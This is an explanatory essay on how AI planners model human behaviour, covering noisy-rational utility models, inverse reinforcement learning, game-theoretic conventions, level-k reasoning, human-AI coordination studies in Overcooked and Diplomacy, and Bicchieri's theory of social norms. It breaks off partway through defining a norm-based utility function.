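# Predicting human behaviour for AI planning when expectations, social norms and goals vary

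## How AI planners predict people with a fixed utility function

An AI planner is a program that compares possible courses of action by their likely results and picks one. When people are nearby, the results depend partly on what those people do, so the planner tries to predict their behaviour. A common method comes from economics. It assumes that each person has a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and that the person mostly picks actions that lead to high scores, with some random error. The usual version keeps this function fixed, so it does not change over time or with what other people expect. Real people act on what they expect of one another, follow norms only under certain conditions, switch goals in the middle of a task, form habits, and sometimes come to want different things. Whether a planner needs to represent all of this depends on where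 the fixed version predicts wrongly.

### The car and the pedestrian

An automated car approaching a crosswalk where someone is standing at the kerb has to choose a speed before the pedestrian moves. If it stops for every person near a kerb, it will hardly get through a town, but if it waits until the person steps out, it may not have enough room to brake. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* that the detection and tracking of pedestrians have improved, while planning around their probable responses remains an open problem. They also warn that a car trained among unrealistic simulated pedestrians can respond dangerously to real ones.

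Robot navigation clearly shows how a planner uses a forecast of human behaviour. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a robot that moves among several people in a confined space. Their program divides the floor into a grid and computes the probability that a person will occupy each cell at each of a series of future moments. The route planner adds a penalty of 1,000 points for any step at which the probability of a collision reaches 0.1, plus a small penalty for time, and looks for the route with the lowest total. It plans again as new predictions arrive, which can happen 125 times a second. The robot may drive into a shopper's path if the forecast understates the chance that she will turn left, and it takes a detour or stands still if the forecast overstates that chance.

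### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical framework for such forecasts is the Markov decision process, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) presents as common to economics and machine learning. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the pedestrian's position and the car's distance and speed. In each state, the person can choose among actions, such as stepping out or waiting. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, making it a step-by-step version of a utility function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

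A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To find a good one, the modeller needs the long-run value of an action, which counts the reward it brings now and everything that follows from it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and p the transition probability. The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum picks the best action a′ in each of them. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A perfectly rational person would take the action with the highest Q in every state.

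Wang and colleagues' pedestrian model has a fixed reward function. The pedestrian gains 40 points for reaching the far side and loses 120 for a collision. It also loses 0.02 for each tenth of a second, 3 for coming within three metres of a vehicle, 0.5 for running and 0.1 for stepping back, and it gains a small bonus for progress across the road. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers themselves, then used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to find a policy that scores well in a driving simulator.

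The reward function stayed the same throughout the tests, but the behaviour varied a good deal. The odds that the simulated pedestrian would hesitate before stepping out rose nearly twelvefold with each step from light to medium to heavy traffic. After waiting, it accepted gaps of a length it had refused at first. These changes occurred because the policy's inputs include the movements of nearby cars and the elapsed time. Only the scoring is fixed, so behaviour can vary with the state. Seeing someone wait at a crossing on Monday and walk straight over on Tuesday is therefore not, by itself, evidence against a fixed utility function.

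Limits of perception account for some further variation. People's willingness to step out depends on the speed of the approaching car as well as the time gap, and some researchers have described this as a bias. *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (Wang and Srinivasan, 2023) gave a reward-maximising pedestrian a model of limited human vision, and its decisions showed the same sensitivity to speed. Models in this line of work agree with real people mostly in the direction of effects. Wang and colleagues compare trends, and their pedestrian does not step out at exactly the same moments as human participants.

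### Adding noise

People do not always take the best action, and an observer never knows everything that matters to them. The noisy-rational model, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality, allows for both. In it people choose better actions more often, with a probability proportional to exp(beta × the action's value):

P(a | s) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(beta × Q(s, a′))

The sum is over all actions available to the person. When beta = 0, every action is equally likely, and as beta grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. Beta has meaning only relative to the scale of the values, because doubling every value and halving beta leaves the predictions unchanged.

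Suppose a pedestrian can cross now or wait. Crossing has a utility of 4 for her if the approaching car yields and −20 if it does not, and waiting has a utility of 0. She thinks the car will yield with probability 0.9, so the expected utility of crossing is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−20) = 1.6. With beta = 1, exp(1.6) is about 4.95 and exp(0) is 1, so the car's planner predicts that she will cross with probability 4.95 / 5.95, or about 83%.

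Researchers interpret the 17 in different ways. In Rawat and Rust's economic derivation, the person makes no mistakes. Each action has a visible value plus a random extra value that the person knows but the observer does not. If these extras follow a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, the observer's probabilities take exactly the exponential form above. Other researchers treat the same randomness as the person's error. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), beta measures how well the robot's model explains the person's motion. The formula is the same in each case, but the interpretations suggest different responses when a forecast fails. Under the economic interpretation, the modeller should look for something missing from the description of the situation, while under the robotic one, the robot should lower beta, spread its predictions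 more widely and keep its distance.

Lu and colleagues apply the robotic reading and add uncertainty about the person's goal. In their example, a shopper's goal could be any item on a grocery store's shelves, and a step is worth more the closer the shopper is to the goal and the less effort the step takes. The robot starts with equal belief in every combination of a goal and a value of beta (0.1, 0.5 or 1.5). After each observed step, it multiplies its belief in each combination by the probability that the noisy-rational model gives to that step, then rescales the beliefs so that they sum to one. A few steps towards the tea strengthen its belief that tea is the goal, while wandering strengthens its belief in a low beta. The robot keeps updating because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, both preferences and rationality may change over time.

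The exponential form has known weaknesses even when what people want stays the same. In *LESS is More*, Bobu and Scobee (2020) note that it was developed for choices among separate options, each with its own utility, whereas a person walking through a room chooses from a continuum of paths. They propose a version that also accounts for the distance between paths, and it explained people's behaviour better in their user study. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a more serious weakness. The standard model treats the error in each choice as independent, so mistakes should average out, but people tend to repeat theirs. When they do, the model predicts no better than a random baseline in some environments.

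### Inferring the reward from behaviour

The values in the formula have to come from somewhere. Designers can write them down, as Wang and colleagues did, or infer them from what people do. Ng and Russell introduced the second approach in 2000 under the name of inverse reinforcement learning. Many versions exist, and a typical one runs as follows:

1. Record people's actions and the states in which they took them.
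2. Guess a reward function, often a weighted sum of features such as time spent waiting and distance from the nearest car.
3. Solve the Markov decision process to get the policy that a noisy-rational person with that reward function would follow.
4. Compare the policy with the recordings. If real pedestrians keep further from cars than the policy does, the weight on distance is too low.
5. Adjust the weights and return to step 3, until the average feature totals match.

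When they match, Rawat and Rust explain, the weights are also the ones that make the recorded behaviour most probable. They report that Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in a held-out test sample. They also report that Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But route choice is a favourable case, because a driver with a destination has one goal for the whole trip and other people rarely care which street she takes.

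Step 3 makes an implicit assumption about how people plan. As Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, the standard method treats people as if they summed up reward over all future steps. The researchers tested this assumption on recordings of 52 people trying to cross a simulated street. Each person had 30 seconds to reach the other side, and a score rewarded progress and penalised collisions. At every moment, participants could move in one of four directions or do nothing. On street layouts not used in training, a standard method predicted 54.9% of actions correctly. A version that assumes people look only a limited number of steps ahead, with the number varying by situation, predicted 64.7%. The two methods learned similar reward functions (correlation about 0.75), which suggests that much of the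 gain came from more accurately modelling how people plan rather than what they want.

A program that learned to copy the recorded actions, without using a reward function, did even better and got 68.9% right. This makes it hard to justify utility functions by their predictive record alone. The usual defence is that a reward function can produce a forecast for circumstances nobody has recorded, where an imitation program has no actions to copy. Wang and colleagues make a related point about deep networks that predict pedestrians from video, which is that the data contain too few of the rare, dangerous moments that matter most. Kim and colleagues' result does not settle the dispute, since their unseen layouts belonged to the same game. The defence also requires the inferred reward function to be the right one, but different reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well.

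### What makes the utility function fixed

The mathematics so far does not specify how long a reward function lasts or how widely it applies. In practice modellers assume that it is stable over time, does not depend on what other people expect, and is the same in every situation where the planner uses it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises all three assumptions, calling such a reward function static, asocial and acontextual.

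Stability over time means that crossing quickly is worth as much to the pedestrian next year as it is today. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences change as people adapt to what is available to them, learn what they enjoy, reconsider what they value, and sometimes deliberately try to acquire a taste.

A fixed utility function does not depend on what other people expect, but a pedestrian who has one can still respond to a car and hold beliefs about what its driver will do. Those beliefs affect how likely she thinks each outcome is, but not how much she values it. The assumption excludes a pedestrian who is less keen to cross because the parents waiting beside her with small children think that nobody should cross on red. Some robot planners simplify further. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* assumes that the human does not react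 to the robot at all, partly so that the robot never relies on people to get out of its way.

A planner with a fixed utility function uses the same function in every situation. The function can still give different rewards in rain and sunshine if the state includes the weather. But the planner can mispredict people when their trade-offs depend on something the state leaves out. For example, it might learn weights from commuters on a weekday and apply them to the same people when they are out with their families.

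Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept a single scale of reward in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how they weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. They also think a system can reasonably treat preferences as static and asocial when its interactions with people are brief and can be separated from their wider social context. A car's encounter with a pedestrian lasts only a few seconds, but it is less clearly separable from social context, because two parties deciding who goes first are already in a social situation.

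### Forecasting people and serving them

An AI system can use a utility function to predict what a person will do, and also to decide what to bring about on someone's behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish these two uses. The claim that people approximately maximise a utility function is descriptive and can be tested against their behaviour. Even perfect predictions would not establish the normative claim that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences, or some total of everyone's preferences.

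A self-driving car's forecast that a pedestrian will step out against the light does not imply approval. How the car should weigh her safety against its passenger's hurry is a question of law and ethics, whatever her utility function looks like. The car needs her utility function only to predict what she will do, so a reward function that misdescribes what she wants is good enough as long as it gives the right probabilities in the situations the car will meet. The same mistake could be serious in an assistant that acts for her.

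### What could vary at the crossing

The 83% forecast depends on every number that went into it. Beta might be lower for a pedestrian who is looking at her phone. Her goal might change if she remembers something she left at home, and crossing would then no longer be worth 4 to her. The payoffs might also depend on whether the people around her are crossing, and on whether they would disapprove if she crossed, as they would if it broke a social norm. The 0.9 is her estimate of what the driver, or the car's software, is about to do, and it may be wrong. It may also depend on what she thinks the driver or the software expects her to do, while the car is itself predicting what she will do.

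## How people's actions depend on what they expect of one another

The pedestrian in the crossing example put the chance that the car would yield at 0.9, and the noisy-rational model gave an 83% chance that she would cross. Suppose she has just watched two drivers ignore someone else at the same crossing, and she lowers her estimate to 0.7. The expected utility of crossing falls to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−20) = −3.2, compared with 0 for waiting. With beta = 1, the chance that she crosses is exp(−3.2) / (exp(−3.2) + 1), or about 4%.

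The pedestrian wants what she wanted before. Only her empirical expectation, her belief about what other people will do, has changed. A fixed utility function can account for this if the planner models her beliefs separately. A model that treats other people only as moving objects records the car's position and speed but not what the pedestrian expects of the driver, so it must give the same forecast for a trusting pedestrian and a wary one.

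Such a model can also lead the planner to the wrong utilities. A planner might assume that everyone puts the chance of yielding at 0.9, but learn from recordings of people who actually put it at 0.7 and cross 4% of the time. If it keeps the benefit of crossing at 4, it can fit the recordings only by setting the utility of a collision to −68, because 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−68) = −3.2. This value fits the recordings perfectly but gives the wrong reason why people rarely cross. At another crossing, the same people might put the chance of yielding at 0.95. Even if the planner used that figure, it would predict that 60% of them cross, whereas 94% actually would.

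The mistake does little harm as long as people's expectations follow from things the planner can see. If pedestrians judged drivers only by their speed, a policy learned from recordings that include speed would capture the effect of their expectations. The mistake causes problems when expectations change but the scene looks the same, for example after the police begin to fine drivers who fail to yield.

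### Games with more than one stable outcome

How often drivers yield depends on what they expect pedestrians to do, which complicates the obvious remedy of giving the model pedestrian the true frequency. Suppose the driver's payoff is -1 if he yields, because he loses time, -20 if there is a collision, and 0 if he drives past a waiting pedestrian. Each cell below lists the pedestrian's payoff first, then the driver's.

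| | Driver yields | Driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 4, −1 | −20, −20 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action. This game has two equilibria in which neither party acts at random. In one she crosses and he yields, and in the other she waits and he drives on. A driver who thinks she will cross with probability q expects to lose 20q by driving on, so he should yield whenever q is above 5%. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that he will yield, she crosses with probability 83%, and a driver who knows this will yield. At 70%, she crosses with probability 4%, and a driver who knows this will drive on. Two towns whose residents have identical utilities could therefore settle into opposite habits, and in each town experience would confirm what people already expected.

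The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives an even simpler case. Two people want to meet for dinner and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not, and neither cares which restaurant it is. Knowing their utility functions therefore does not help predict where either of them will go.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied such games in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People can often solve them by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out so that each expects the other to choose it. If the two ate at Luigi's last time, Luigi's stands out, even though the food is no better than at Fabio's. A planner that scores only outcomes cannot predict this choice. It needs information about which features of the situation people notice and which they expect others to notice.

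A shared signal can also help people coordinate. Suppose two diners prefer different restaurants, and each gets a payoff of 2 for meeting at their favourite, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 if they don't meet. If they choose independently at random, using the probabilities that form an equilibrium, each can expect only 2/3 because they often miss each other. If both follow the same coin toss, they always meet and each can expect 3/2. A traffic light coordinates drivers in this way, and the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have proposed that conventions in general are equilibria of this kind, called correlated equilibria.

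Expectations can also keep people in an outcome that they all like less than another they could reach. In Rousseau's stag hunt, two hunters get 2 each if they both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts it alone gets nothing, and one who hunts hares gets 1 whatever the other does. A hunter should therefore hunt the stag only if he thinks the other will do so with probability above one half. Villagers who hunt hares year after year may seem to dislike venison when they actually prefer it but don't expect one another to hunt the stag.

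### Convention and common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis turned Schelling's ideas into a definition of convention in 1969. In his account, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
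5. everyone would prefer that all conform to some other, incompatible regularity, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.

A common example is the side of the road people drive on, which depends on the side they expect others to use. British and French drivers can share the goal of getting home without a collision and still drive on different sides. An automated car that moves from Calais to Dover must predict that other drivers will drive on the left, but it can keep the same model of their utilities.

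Lewis also required that all of this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late. They have mutual knowledge of this, but each may not know that the others know. The higher layers matter because the pedestrian crosses if she expects the driver to yield, and he yields if he expects her to cross. To predict him, she needs to consider what he expects of her, which includes what he thinks she expects of him.

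Critics have disputed almost every part of the definition. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the requirement of common knowledge. It seems too strong for a large society, where a new convention could hardly spread if everyone first had to know what everyone else knew about it. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe their language is the only possible one, and so follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative. Margaret Gilbert objected that a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if few of them still do so. She also argued that conventions concern how people should behave as well as how they do, which brings in normative expectations.

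These are objections to a philosophical analysis, and a planner needs less than Lewis required. It must model people as conforming if they expect enough others to, and it needs information about what they expect. It has to learn those expectations from observation. It cannot infer them from people's utilities because, by condition 5, another regularity would have served as well.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

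Level-k models limit how many steps players reason through, since people do not work through an endless series of expectations about expectations. A level-0 player does not think about the others at all. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and does the same, and so on.

The standard test is a number-guessing game, also called the beauty contest. Players choose a number at the same time, and the one closest to p times the average wins (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the range is 0 to 100 and p is 2/3, level-0 players, who guess at random, average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses 2/3 × 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33 and chooses 22, and a level-3 player chooses 15. In general,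 a level-k player guesses 50 × p^k. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) uses this rule for its simulated players.

In a game where players guess a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins, the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments are the classic evidence that people often guess higher. Level 1 players guess 33 because they expect an average of 50, and level 2 players guess 22 because they expect everyone else to guess 33. In a large room split evenly between the two levels, the average is about 28 and the winning number about 18.5, so a player who reasons all the way down to 0 loses to one who stops at 22. All the players have the same fixed utility function, because they all want to win, and their guesses differ only because they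 have different beliefs about one another.

In 2004, Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed the cognitive-hierarchy model, a variant in which players believe the others are spread over all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of about 42 and guesses 28 instead of 22. This is more plausible than assuming that everyone else is exactly one level below, but the modeller has to supply the proportion of players at each level.

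The predictions of both models depend a good deal on what level 0 does. In the number game, 50 is a natural starting point, but the crossing has at least two. If a level-0 pedestrian crosses half the time, a level-1 driver yields, and a level-2 pedestrian, who expects this, crosses. If a level-0 driver drives on, a level-1 pedestrian waits, and a level-2 driver, who expects her to wait, also drives on. The predictions are opposite even though the payoffs are the same. Level-k models thus replace an endless regress with two quantities that a planner must estimate from data, the starting point and the depth. The depth may change over time. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) distinguishes a level that a player chooses once from a level that changes over repeated rounds, and places human behaviour in the second category.

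### A riot of 100 and a riot of one

In a crowd, small differences between people can matter more than their average. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considered decisions between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each. He assumed that people are rational and their preferences stay fixed. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she does. For example, joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one participant, and people differ in how much safety they want.

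Suppose each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends with one participant because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining.

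The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting the first evening as the work of a crowd of radicals and the second as one disturbed person acting in front of solid citizens. He warned that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what a group does. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference when it explains each person's action by her own reward and leaves out how many people had already acted. It would infer from the first crowd that people like to riot, and from the second that nearly everyone prefers not to.

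If F(x) is the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) is the share that has joined by time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops where F(r) = r. A planner could use this equation to forecast how many people at a red light will follow the first one across, but it would need the whole distribution of thresholds, and a small error at the low end could reverse the forecast. Something similar happens outside thought experiments. In one case described in Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, a committed minority had won no converts at all until the experimenters added a single person to it.

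Granovetter's rioters react to what they see others do, but people who have to decide before seeing anyone act need beliefs about one another's thresholds. Michael Chwe modelled this in 1999. According to University of Illinois course slides, his model assumes that each person knows the thresholds only of those who talk to her, and that she will join a revolt only if she can count on enough participants, including herself. Two people who would each join if the other did may therefore both stay at home, because neither knows the other's threshold.

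### Partners who had only ever played with themselves

Artificial agents can have the same problem as the two towns. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against or alongside copies of itself. Programs trained this way can be poor teammates, although self-play produced superhuman play in chess and Go, and for several years it was natural to hope that it would produce good teammates too.

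Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explained why it is riskier to assume perfect play from a partner than from an opponent. In a purely competitive game, an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that prepared for perfect play. In their example, the agent expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7. When the two sides share a payoff, the same assumption can hurt both. The agent aims for a joint outcome worth 8, but its partner does something else and both get 1.

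To test this, they built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a dish for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a program to imitate the players. They then trained one agent by self-play and another to cooperate with the imitation program. They also built a stand-in for a human partner from separate recordings. In simulation, the self-play agent did extremely well with a copy of itself but far worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the imitation program did much better with the same stand-in.

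Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with 60 people, each of whom played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat the self-play agents in three of the kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Their observations suggest why the self-play agents did worse. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually travelled in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, and the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. Either direction works if both cooks choose it, so this is a coordination game like the Luigi's and Fabio's example, and the self-play agents had already settled on a direction while training with copies of themselves.

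Both players wanted the same soup delivered, and the agent knew its partner's exact rewards. It failed because it was wrong about what its partner would do.

### Planning that stays close to human play

Programs trained to imitate experts tend to play worse than the experts. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combined imitation with planning. The main test was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe, give their orders simultaneously, and can hardly succeed without helping one another. The version used did not allow conversation, so players could signal only through their moves.

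Their algorithm, piKL, starts from a policy τ learned by imitating people. Each player then maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's policy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. If λ is very large, the player simply imitates people, and if λ is 0, the player ignores them. For fixed beliefs about the other players, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

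This is the noisy-rational model with beta = 1/λ, except that each action's weight is multiplied by how often people choose that action anyway. For the earlier pedestrian, who puts the chance of yielding at 0.9, crossing is worth 1.6. If recordings show that people in situations like hers cross only 20% of the time, then with λ = 1 the weights are 0.2 × 4.95 for crossing and 0.8 × 1 for waiting, and the forecast probability that she crosses falls from 83% to 55%. If τ is the same for all actions, the method leads to what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone is noisy-rational and responds to others who are too.

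With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders in Diplomacy about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.001, it beat unregularised planning by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. An agent that had learned by self-play from scratch predicted only 29.1% of human orders. All of these matches were between programs, so they could not show how well piKL would play with people.

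Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran that test in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, treats the other players as a mixture of types, some close to the imitation policy and some more calculating, but plays a calculating strategy itself. In 200 games involving 62 people, one program played against six humans who did not know which player it was. An even share of the score would be about 14%. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, ranking first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA, an agent trained by self-play, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd, although the same training method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game.

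The error margins were about four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The results also do not clearly distinguish Diplodocus from an agent that averaged 23% and was trained simply to exploit the imitation policy. The gap between these agents and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Whether agents need human data

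Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play across many different kitchens might be an alternative to using human data. An agent trained this way might be unable to rely on the quirks of any one kitchen, and so might learn more general habits that people share. Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that their agents worked well with people.

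In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, though, agents trained by self-play in many layouts still formed private conventions in a simple game where two agents must meet at the same goal. With a new partner in a new layout, they earned about half as much as agents trained by a method that varied both. That method first trains several agents by self-play across many layouts, then trains a final agent to cooperate with all of them at various stages of their learning. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some of these training partners preferred to move clockwise and others anticlockwise, so the final agent had to work out which direction its partner preferred.

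Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play with this agent and five others in two of the original Overcooked kitchens. Their agent scored highest on average, although it had never trained in either kitchen, and people rated it the most adaptable. It also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires predicting its partner, and it anticipated people's movements better than chance. It put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on its partner to add another when the partner was skilled, but finished a different pot itself when the partner was weak.

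This weakens the case that a cooperative agent must learn from human data, but it supports representing what a partner is likely to do, since the agent's advantage came from telling partners apart. An earlier user study, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), had similar results. The convention that self-play had found suited only half of the situations in which the choice of convention mattered, and an agent trained on several conventions did better with the study's 25 human partners. But a kitchen allows few ways of dividing the work. Diplomacy allows far more possible conventions, and language more still, so an agent trained with every partner its designers could generate might still never have practised with one that used English.

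AI agents also still coordinate less well with people than with other programs. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with several kinds of agent, and these teams generally scored lower than teams made up only of programs, partly because the people varied in experience. Some researchers now try to estimate how deeply a partner reasons. The agent in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) does this during play, and it usually classified two standard Overcooked programs as level-0 partners. It may not classify people as reliably, since they change their approach as they get to know a partner.

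In a 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, participants learned the self-play agents' rigid routes and kept out of their way, which may be why those agents did less badly with people than in simulation. The imitation program could not adapt like this, because the researchers had modelled human behaviour as fixed. Recordings of people playing with one another may therefore be a poor guide to how they play with a machine, because they have separate expectations of the machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports an experiment in which people played the number-guessing game for money against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Both programs, now long out of date, guessed 50, like a player who has not thought about the others.

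## Social norms as preferences that depend on expectations

In the examples so far, a pedestrian who changed her mind about the driver still wanted the same things. Now suppose the pedestrian light is red and several people are waiting beside her. The car is as likely to yield as before and she is in as much of a hurry, but she prefers to wait because the others are waiting and she believes they think she should wait too. She would cross at a corner where everyone ignores the light. Her expectations now affect what she prefers to do, as well as what she thinks will happen.

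### Bicchieri's definition

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built a theory of social norms on conditional preferences, which hold only if certain expectations about other people are met. She defines a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). The definition concerns a rule, a type of situation and a population. The situation must be a mixed-motive game, in which people's interests partly conflict but they can all gain by cooperating. The rule is a social norm if a large enough part of the population meets two conditions:

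1. **Contingency.** They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. **Conditional preference.** They prefer to follow the rule in such situations, provided that they have both of these expectations:
   - an empirical expectation that enough other people follow it;
   - a normative expectation that enough other people expect them to follow it and, for some individuals, may also punish or reward them.

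The contingency condition matters because norms apply only to certain kinds of situation. A norm of returning favours may not cover a gift that was really a bribe. People's behaviour can therefore depend on how they classify a situation, which small cues can affect. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) describes an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which prison inmates tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the number of heads. They misreported 20% of the time, or 32% if the researchers had first reminded them of their criminal identity. Many experiments that use such reminders have failed to replicate, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

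How many people count as "enough" in the second condition varies from person to person. One person may follow a rule if half the others do, while another may follow it only if nearly everyone does. People also differ in what the normative expectation has to include. Some comply because they accept that other people have a legitimate claim on them, while others comply only if they might be punished.

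A norm can exist without anyone following it, because the definition requires only that enough people would follow it if their expectations were met. People may also avoid the situations it covers. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, which later researchers have disputed. Turnbull reported that the Ik mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour, and hunted in secret so that they would not have to share. Recordings of the Ik would show very little sharing, so a program trained on them might wrongly infer that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, when such a norm was the reason for their secrecy.

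### How norms differ from customs, conventions and moral rules

Bicchieri returned to these distinctions in *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild* (2016). People following a social norm may behave just like people following another kind of pattern. They differ in whether they would carry on if their expectations changed.

| Pattern | Example | Depends on what others do? | Depends on what others think one should do? |
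|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | Using an umbrella in the rain | No | No |
| Moral rule | Keeping a religious diet even if fellow believers do not | No | No |
| Descriptive norm | Wearing high heels because they are in fashion | Yes | No |
| Convention | Driving on the right | Yes | No |
| Social norm | Dividing a cake equally when one could take more | Yes | Yes |

People follow a custom because it meets a need, and they follow a moral rule because they are convinced it is right. A descriptive norm in Bicchieri's sense can rest on one-sided expectations, since a woman who copies a film star's shoes does not suppose that the star expects her to. Conventions, as Lewis defined them, rest on mutual expectations. Sweden could switch its traffic from left to right on a single day in 1967 because conforming was in each driver's own interest. A social norm often asks people to give something up, so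 believing that others will comply may not be enough to make them comply too.

The same behaviour can reflect different kinds of preference in different people. Someone who splits a sum of money equally may want a fair result for its own sake, or may do it because others do and expect it of her. Bicchieri suggests asking people what they would do if their expectations were not met. A man who always tells the truth may never have wondered whether he would continue in a world of liars. If he finds that he would not, his preference for honesty was conditional all along. Recordings of his past behaviour could not show this unless he had at some point lived among liars.

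### A utility function with a norm in it

Bicchieri also proposed a utility function for people who follow a norm. In Bicchieri and Sontuoso's notation it is

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ × max[s₋ⱼ ∈ L₋ⱼ] max[m ≠ j] { πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0 }

In words, a person's utility is her own payoff minus a personal weight times the largest loss that a violation causes anyone other than the violator. The symbols mean the following:

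- s is the combination of everyone's actions, and Uᵢ(s) is its utility to person i.
- πᵢ(s) is i's material payoff, such as money or time saved.
- kᵢ is i's sensitivity to the norm. It is zero for someone who does not care about the norm at all.
- j is the person who breaks the norm, who may be i or somebody else.
- s₋ⱼ is what everyone except j does, and L₋ⱼ is the set of such combinations for which the norm tells j how to act.
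- Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is the action that the norm prescribes for j.
- m is any player other than j. The difference inside the braces is what m would have received if j had complied, minus what m actually receives.
- The two "max" operators select the largest such loss, and the 0 means that a violation that hurts nobody has no norm cost.

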